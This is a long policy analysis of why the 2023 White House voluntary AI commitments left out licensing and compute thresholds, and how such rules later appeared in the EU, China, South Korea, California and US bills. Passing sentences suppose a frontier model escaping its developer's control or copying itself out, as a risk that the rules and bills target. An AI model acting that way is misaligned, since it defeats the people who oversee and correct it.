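The White House text is the best evidence that officials saw the commitments as temporary. It calls them "only a first step", describes them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and promises more executive action and bipartisan legislation. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House said it was securing steps from companies "now" while it moved "urgently on regulatory action". An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) also described the commitments as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for laws in Congress.

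An official told reporters that the administration was in touch with Congress about legislation and that the commitments did not remove the need for it, according to Axios. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was planning a comprehensive framework within months. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told Common Dreams that her organisation and the administration "both agree that voluntary commitments are not enough". Paul Scharre of CNAS called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

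The strongest argument for this explanation is that the commitments were a stopgap. Congress would need months or years to pass a law, while companies could start testing and reporting at once.

But an administration can sincerely want a law and have little prospect of passing one, and it is easy to call a modest agreement a first step. The clause that keeps the promises in force until regulation arrives refers only to regulations "covering substantially the same issues", such as testing, security and watermarks. It does not indicate that officials planned to add licences or new rules on liability. A plan to legislate later also does not explain why the first step left out something as simple as protecting whistleblowers.

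The British government took a different position. On 26 October 2023, the day before the UK published its Emerging Processes document, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that "the UK's answer is not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, because Britain would "always have a presumption" in favour of encouraging innovation. He also asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He gave much the same two reasons when asked about it again, according to City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak*.

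Lack of understanding is a version of the immaturity argument and should weaken as governments learn more, whereas a standing presumption in favour of innovation could apply indefinitely. Sunak did not say how much understanding would be enough for legislation.

Sunak accepted that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", since only they were testing their models and they had incentives to compete on speed. He proposed relying on public expertise instead, pointing to the £100 million already invested in a government taskforce and announcing the AI Safety Institute. In the speech, he offered the institute no legal power to demand access to a model and relied on the access that companies had already granted, so independent scrutiny still depended on their cooperation.

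Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023) that Sunak's premise ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. He and Sunak were partly talking about different things. Researchers knew much more about biased algorithms, for instance, than about whether a future model could help somebody build a weapon. Mittelstadt's objection is strong against a general reluctance to regulate AI, but weaker on the dangers that most concerned the summit.

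Later American policy shows how easily a plan to legislate can fail. An executive order of June 2026 created another voluntary framework, under which frontier companies share models with federal evaluators. According to Koonin, the order expressly rules out being read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance before release. A different president issued it, so it is weak evidence of what Biden's officials intended in 2023. Their own attempts to legislate before they left office in January 2025 are better evidence.

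### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations lead to different expectations about the five proposals. The table states each explanation in a fairly pure form so that later events can count against it.

| Explanation | Which proposals should be missing | What companies should have said | When and where the proposals should return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal form | Licensing, compute thresholds and liability. Promises of audits and whistleblower protection should be present. | No particular view, since company opposition plays no part in the explanation. | In laws or executive orders, wherever a government has the authority. Companies could adopt audits and whistleblower protection at any time. |
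| Bargaining | Whatever is costly or lets outsiders overrule the company, even if a company could promise it. | Opposition in public or in lobbying, or support for the idea combined with resistance to actual bills. | Where companies have less influence or a scandal has weakened them. Elsewhere, bills should fail or become weaker. |
| Immaturity | Licensing and audits above all, because they depend most on tests and standards. Whistleblower protection should be present. | "Not yet", with conditions that they later accept as met. | After the tests, standards and auditors exist, with licensing among the last. |
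| Sequence | Proposals that need legislation, which governments are saving for a bill. | Acceptance that laws are coming, and comments on their content. | Within a few years, in bills from the governments that brokered the promises. |

All four explanations predict that licensing would be missing, so its absence does little to distinguish them. The absence of whistleblower protection is more informative because companies could have promised it without a new law or test. Of the four explanations, only bargaining readily accounts for that omission. It is also possible that hardly anybody thought of whistleblower protection, which is consistent with the May 2023 survey.

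The timing of later rules helps distinguish the immaturity explanation from the sequence explanation. If governments were waiting until they knew more, rules that require little knowledge should have come early. A compute threshold is crude, but it is one such rule, because a developer can estimate the compute for a training run in advance without knowing what the model will be able to do. Mandatory audits should have taken longer, because somebody first had to write standards and train auditors. If governments were instead following a plan to legislate, the five proposals might have returned together in a single bill.

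Companies' public statements are weaker evidence than their responses to actual bills. If a company praised licensing in general and then supported a workable licensing bill, that would count against the bargaining explanation. Opposing every such bill would fit the explanation well, unless the company's objections concerned defects that the bill's supporters also recognised.

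## Licensing, which some companies backed and no text contained

On 21 July 2023, the day Microsoft signed the White House commitments, its president Brad Smith also endorsed regulation that would create a "licensing regime for highly capable models", the Associated Press reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had proposed licensing to the Senate two months earlier. None of the eight commitments mentioned licensing.

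### What a licence would involve

Most safety law punishes companies after they break a rule. Under a licensing law, an activity is illegal until an authority permits it, so the developer has to make its case before starting. Anderljung and colleagues described two stages at which a government could require a license for an AI model.

To get a deployment licence, a developer would train and test its model and then show the authority that it had met safety standards, such as those on risk assessment and outside scrutiny. The authority would permit wide release for as long as the developer kept to the standards. Similarly, a company can sell a drug only after proper testing.

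Anderljung and colleagues thought a deployment licence might be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff and paid testers are often already using it by then. Some developers may never release a model widely and may instead sell intellectual property they create with it. A development licence would therefore apply earlier. The applicant might have to show that it could protect its models from theft, kept a register of safety incidents and assessed the risks before each new training run.

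The United States has precedents for requiring permission at the research stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate and must fly under restrictions, because testing an aircraft is itself risky. The Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, go through security risk assessments, follow handling rules and submit to inspections. Anderljung and colleagues cite the programme as an example of approval during development, even though it uses the word "register".

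A licence could apply to the company or to the activity, a choice they mention only in a footnote. If the company holds the licence, as a bank does, the authority examines its security and procedures and then lets it train several models. This is cheaper for everyone, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model. If each model or training run needs its own licence, the authority examines what might do harm directly, but it needs tests good enough to judge the danger.

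An authority would refuse applicants that did not meet the standards and could revoke the licences of companies that stopped meeting them. Financial supervisors in the EU already have this power over banks. In the United States, a company could challenge a revocation in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) found that the First Amendment's protection of free speech may cover some algorithms and outputs but does not rule out model licensing. The agency would need proper legal authority, and the government would have to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. Once it had that interest, the developer could normally expect notice and a chance to object before the government took the model off the market.

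Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. Aircraft and medicines are also easier to license because regulators know what they are approving. Carpenter and Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that the American system of drug approval would fit frontier models badly if governments simply copied it, because the product is hard to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas users can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. An authority would have to decide which of these changes needed a new licence.

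### Who wanted licences in 2023

In his Senate testimony of May 2023, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. Smith took a similar position soon afterwards, and Microsoft's policy blueprint of that month, *Governing AI*, proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for operators of the data centres that run them.

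Licensing also had support outside the companies. Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, called for a licensing regime under which powerful models would need guarantees of security before deployment. The executive director of CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body "to license AI software". Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70%. These polls are weak evidence of support for any actual law, because few respondents can have had a particular design in mind.

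Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licensing in a legislative outline on 8 September 2023. The outline, published by Blumenthal's office, would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would share enforcement with other authorities, possibly including state attorneys general.

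This scheme was broader than the one Anderljung and colleagues had in mind, because it would already have covered GPT-4. The outline was also vaguer, because it did not specify whether a company would need a licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023).

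### The objections and the replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who often criticise inflated claims about AI, made the best-known case against licensing in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology), they argued that malicious developers would not apply for licences. To catch them, governments would have to monitor data centres for large training runs, which would become harder every year because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image classifier to the same performance became 44 times cheaper. Training Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of mid-2023, took 60 days on 384 specialised chips (GPUs).

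Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that such a run cost less than $1 million, which holds at the lowest rental price they quoted. At the highest, the cost is about $2.3 million, although bulk buyers pay less. A great many organisations could afford either amount. They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought this would gain a few years at most.

Supporters of licensing can accept much of this and still want the few years' delay. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a model becomes less risky as society gets better at defending itself, for example when companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences. A delay is useful if people build such defences in the meantime. The most powerful models are also still expensive, even as the cost of matching last year's falls, and in 2023 few companies could build them. The difficulty of enforcement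 is therefore a strong objection to licensing as a permanent barrier but a weaker one to licensing as a delay.

A second objection concerns market power. Reason (2023), a libertarian magazine, argued that licensing favours large companies, which can afford to deal with the bureaucracy and can influence the requirements to keep newcomers out. Narayanan and Kapoor worried about leaving the best models to a handful of companies. Thousands of applications might share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one hiring tool might face the same tool at every employer. Those companies would also have great influence over which opinions chatbots could express.

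Anderljung and colleagues shared the concern about incumbents and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. To prevent industry from controlling the regulator, they also suggested including a wide range of interests in rulemaking, drawing on independent expertise, rotating officials, and requiring former regulators to wait before working for companies they had regulated. Blumenthal and Hawley also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules. These measures would help protect the regulator from industry influence. They would do less to reduce the cost of applying for a license, though a high enough threshold would exempt most small companies.

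The objections about enforcement and market power seem to conflict, since a rule that nobody can enforce should not shut anyone out of the market. Both could still be true if honest newcomers paid for compliance while criminals ignored the law. But that would probably not last, because if training became so cheap that anyone could evade the rules, licensed companies would struggle to keep their market power.

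Defenders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, object to licensing for a more basic reason. An authority can revoke permission for a model that runs on a company's own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. It would therefore have to be very sure that a model was safe before allowing its release, and might rarely allow it. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this a mistake. They argued that experience in computer security suggests dealing with risks openly is better than relying on secrecy, and that a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profit organisations would be better at finding a model's problems.

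Supporters want to decide before release mainly because weights cannot be recalled afterwards. Who is right depends largely on the model. Public scrutiny is worth more than control when a model adds little to what people can already do. But if a model could design a pandemic pathogen, people who had already downloaded the weights would keep them, even if outsiders found the problem quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that open models carried risks and needed some guardrails.

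Others doubted that a single agency could regulate AI. Reason pointed out that a regulator for such a general technology could interfere in nearly every sector of the economy. Guha and colleagues warned of redundant or conflicting powers, because many agencies already had some authority over AI. Licensing only the most powerful models would largely avoid this problem, since existing agencies would remain responsible for particular uses. The Blumenthal-Hawley outline risked more overlap because it also covered facial recognition. Brookings, however, argued that licensing only the largest efforts would be an especially inadequate form of oversight.

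### What the companies' support shows

Two of the seven original signatories had publicly asked for an outside authority that could overrule them. The simplest version of the bargaining explanation, that companies refused whatever would let an outsider overrule them, therefore cannot fully explain why the commitments left out licensing.

OpenAI and Microsoft risked little by supporting licensing, however, because in July 2023 there was no bill to require a licence and no official who could refuse one for GPT-5. Critics also noted that both companies could afford the compliance costs better than most competitors. The White House needed seven companies to sign one text, and Meta, which disagreed with most of the others about releasing model weights, had more to lose from licensing than Microsoft did. Because every company had to accept the text, it was likely to reflect the views of the least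 willing, even if others would have gone further.

Altman's later testimony suggests that the early support for licensing was weak. At another Senate hearing, in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval for AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Cruz's question was loaded and was not limited to the most powerful models, so the answer did not strictly contradict Altman's 2023 proposal. But it was not the answer one would expect from a company still pressing for a licensing agency.

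For the White House text itself, legal form remains a sufficient explanation, since no pledge could have created a licensing authority.

### From a licence to compulsory testing

Blumenthal and Hawley returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with a bill that did not require a licence. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would create a Department of Energy programme to test systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Those that did not comply would be barred from deploying their systems and fined at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

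The department would run classified tests, including attacks by skilled red teams, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill does not require a system to pass these tests, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive a report that its system was likely to escape human control, and release it the next day without breaking the Act. A licensing authority could refuse permission for the release based on the same report.

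The Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements" based on the test results. The senators had wanted licences straight away in 2023, but two years later they proposed to gather evidence first and consider licences afterwards, as the immaturity explanation predicts. Politics may explain the change equally well, because President Trump was moving away from his predecessor's emphasis on safety, as FedScoop noted when the senators introduced the bill. In June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, showed no action on the bill after its referral to a Senate committee on the first day.

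### China's filing rules and the EU's power to withdraw a model

China has had the nearest thing to a licence since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Although this is formally a filing duty, officials examine the model's answers, including on politically sensitive subjects, and companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch.

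For public launches, the Chinese system is therefore close to a deployment licence, but its coverage differs from that of the 2023 proposals. The duty depends on a service's influence on the public, so a modest chatbot can fall under it, while a much more powerful model kept for internal research does not. No one needs permission to train a model. The rules also concentrate on content, whereas Anderljung and colleagues worried about abilities such as designing weapons or evading human control.

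The European Union chose to intervene after release. Under its AI Act, a developer can put a general-purpose model on the market without permission but must meet legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power resembles revoking a licence, and the Commission must find the problem and justify intervening.

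No country appears to have the full licensing system proposed in 2023, under which developers would need permission before training or releasing a frontier model, depending on how dangerous it was. American states have not introduced one either. California, New York and Illinois built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

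### Powers to stop a model

The US government can interrupt access to a model without a licensing law, as it did in June 2026. Anthropic halted access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Export controls are an awkward substitute for a licence because they exist to keep technology from foreign users, not to judge whether a model is safe.

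Several American proposals of 2026 would give the government a dedicated power to stop unsafe models. The House's FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators had drafted a bill that would also allow the government to block such models.

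Anthropic's own draft bill, which it circulated in Congress that autumn, would allow the government to seek a halt to a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused harm on that scale. Because the test concerns future risk, however, a judge could halt a model before harm on that scale occurred.

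Under any of these three proposals, a developer can release a model unless the government acts in time to stop it, whereas a licensing law requires the government's approval first. This difference matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, because under a licensing law the uncertainty delays the release, while under the other proposals it delays the government's decision to intervene.

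The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is the bill closest to the 2023 licensing idea, but it goes far beyond it. It would permanently prohibit AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models and separate approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A company that broke the law could lose its authorisation, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Those provisions amount to licences for both development and deployment,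 but the bill was still in committee in autumn 2026.

| Measure | Must the developer get permission first? | What can stop a model | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licence as proposed in July 2023 | Yes, to deploy and perhaps to develop | Failure to show that it meets safety standards | Not adopted |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | No, but it must take part in testing | Refusal to cooperate, whatever the test results | No recorded progress by June 2026 |
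| China's filing rules | In practice yes, for public services that can influence opinion | A failed security assessment or filing | In force |
| EU AI Act | No | Action by the Commission | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | No | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | Bill |
| Anthropic's draft | No | A court order that the Commerce Department requests | Private draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, to develop and to deploy | Refusal, withdrawal of authorisation or the ban itself | Bill in committee |

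Even groups that campaign for strict regulation had mostly stopped putting licences first. In a letter dated 16 September 2026, a coalition that included the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports gave the Senate its minimum demands: binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), did not mention licences. A government could use licences to enforce binding standards, but it could also rely on inspections and fines.

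Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, which improved the chances of some federal law. But according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump remained president and disliked anything that might hinder the industry, and lawmakers had not settled on the core of a bill. The leading proposals AP listed in December were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and transparency rules. Bills that had not passed by early January 2027 would lapse with the old Congress, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs.

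## Compute thresholds, which entered law within months

On 30 October 2023, just over three months after the Washington announcement, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The compute threshold was the first of the five proposals to enter American law. By 2026 the European Union, South Korea and California also had one in force. Over the same period, compute became a less reliable indicator of what a model could do, and lawmakers began to consider the size of the developer as well.

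### What the number measures

A rule that applies before a model exists needs a trigger that the developer can work out in advance. Training compute can serve as that trigger, but test results cannot because there is no model to test yet. Heim and Koessler (2024) pointed out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a leading model often needs tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so companies already have good reason to estimate the compute accurately beforehand.

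For language models, the usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 comes from counting the arithmetic. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

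6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count toward the compute estimate. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

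Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate the total operations by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full rated speed. At that rate, 20,000 of them would need about six months to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. A cloud company can make this estimate from its billing records without seeing the customer's model or data.

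Compute also correlates loosely with capability. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Training compute indicates how much a developer can afford to spend. One estimate put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and 10^26 at about $70 million, assuming an optimistically low rental price and excluding staff and any computing beyond the main training run. The European Commission's *QA Commissione UE General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of 10^25 operations higher, in the tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, few small developers would reach the threshold.

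### Proposals to set a threshold and enforce it

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a compute threshold. They liked its simplicity but noted that as training methods improve, the same compute produces a more capable model, so models below a fixed threshold become more dangerous over time. They suggested that a formula could lower the threshold based on how new models perform on standard tests. They also worried that a developer could publish a model just below the threshold and somebody else could train it further. One remedy was minimal rules for releasing the weights of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute.

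A threshold is of little use if a developer can exceed it in secret. In March 2023, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a way to detect this. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the declared runs would have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

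Random sampling would make inspections more practical. If a forbidden run used 1% of a company's chips and left a trace on each of them, an inspector who examined 300 randomly chosen chips would find at least one trace about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95).

Shavit compared the scheme to nuclear inspections, which check that countries are not using their enrichment equipment to make weapons. He presented it as a set of technical problems to solve, some of them still open. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold lacked the necessary security features. The scheme could not detect small training runs or stop anyone from copying an existing model.

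*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, October 2023) proposed relying on existing business records instead. Cloud companies would check their largest customers' identities, as banks do, keep records on customers above a compute threshold, and report those that matched a high-risk profile set by the government. The US Department of Commerce would run the scheme and revise the threshold periodically. One advantage over export controls is that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after it has been shipped abroad.

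Cloud checks would miss a company that trains models in its own data centres, as several of the largest developers do. Egan and Heim therefore said the record-keeping might be extended to companies' internal computing. They also noted that the scheme would help the government verify whether companies were keeping the White House commitments.

### Whether a pledge needed a threshold

A law has to define who must obey it, and a compute threshold is one way to do so. A pledge does not need a threshold because it applies to whoever signs it, as OpenAI and Google did with the White House commitments.

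The pledge's legal form explains why it had no threshold for companies, but not why it had none for models. A threshold could have settled which of the companies' models were covered, which the phrase "current industry frontier" left unclear. It could also have determined when a promise applied, such as a promise to tell the government before a very large training run.

The White House pledge more likely left out compute thresholds because legal rules were meant to follow it than because the idea was immature. The July text had promised executive action, and the same administration put a compute figure into a legal order 14 weeks after announcing the pledge, so officials evidently considered compute a usable measure.

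### Executive Order 14110

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, so Biden did not need a vote in Congress. Companies had to notify the government if they were training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected its weights, and share the results of red teaming. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The Commerce Department was to replace these initial thresholds with its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

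Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* noted. The order also took up customer checks, telling the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The department published a draft in January 2024 but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

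These duties amounted to registration, because a company did not have to pass its tests or wait for permission. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) reported that no deployed model met the 10^26 criterion as of mid-2024. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could undo it as quickly as Biden had issued it because neither president needed Congress.

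### The EU's two thresholds

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one before reaching political agreement in December 2023, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

The lower of the two EU figures helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) put it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, images or video. An earlier draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The difference matters for small developers. One of the Commission's examples, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft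 figure but below the final one. A model above 10^23 can still fall outside the rules if it only performs a narrow task.

Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission (2025) counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, as well as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic documentation duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

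A provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can still argue that the model poses no systemic risk, though the Commission may reject the argument, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explained. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 on that date, although lawmakers had just amended other parts of the Act.

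The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

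The first formal requests for information went out within the month, on 24 August according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) or 29 August according to *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq). Some concerned safety and security, and their recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Washington and Seoul commitments gave no authority the power to demand answers.

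### South Korea and California

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the country co-hosted the Seoul summit, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It left the compute threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above the threshold are legally required to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, which would hardly deter a company that can afford to train such a model. The ministry also promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines.

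California came close to adopting a much stricter law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill would also have required audits, protected staff and penalized harm. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, much as Egan and Heim had suggested.

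OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. In August, Wiener amended it, dropping a proposed state agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it. OpenAI's opposition fits the bargaining explanation, since Altman, its chief executive, had asked for licences a year earlier and this bill demanded less. But OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier AI, which is at least consistent with Altman's earlier proposal for a national agency.

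California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected mainly to the threshold, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a model was used in high-risk settings or for important decisions, and for applying strict standards even to basic uses of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

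Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, so he cannot have objected to all compute thresholds. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish information about how they manage risks and to report incidents, so it matters less whether the threshold covers the right models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes the same approach.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Position in late 2026 |
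| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Notify the government and share red-teaming results | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 | Manage risks and report to the ministry | In force |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Follow a safety plan and withhold unreasonably dangerous models | Vetoed September 2024 |
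| SB 53 | 10^26, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish risk information and report incidents | In force |
| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Whether compute still picks out the right models

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. She was also one of 24 people credited on the paper that had offered 10^26 as an example. She called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" and observed that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number.

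Part of her evidence was that small models often beat large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it first appears, because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters. Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times the training compute despite having over 22 times as many parameters. Both models were well below 10^25 FLOP. The comparison shows that better data and methods can outweigh a fivefold difference in compute, but not that a small developer can match the most advanced models of its day.

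Hooker also pointed out that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, and that these problems appear far below either threshold. Supporters of thresholds can agree, because they do not propose them for every kind of harm. Heim and Koessler, for example, wanted privacy and copyright rules to apply regardless of a model's compute, and discrimination rules to depend largely on how people use the model.

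Distillation is a harder problem. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then uses its outputs to train a smaller "student", which may be nearly as capable but take less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU has two partial answers, though neither helps much if the regulator does not know that the student exists. A recital in the AI Act suggests counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, and the Commission can designate the student based on its capabilities.

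Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argued that thresholds make this worse by giving developers another reason to use less compute. This added incentive is probably small for leading companies, which already save a lot of money by training efficiently, but it is stronger for a company whose next model would fall just above the threshold.

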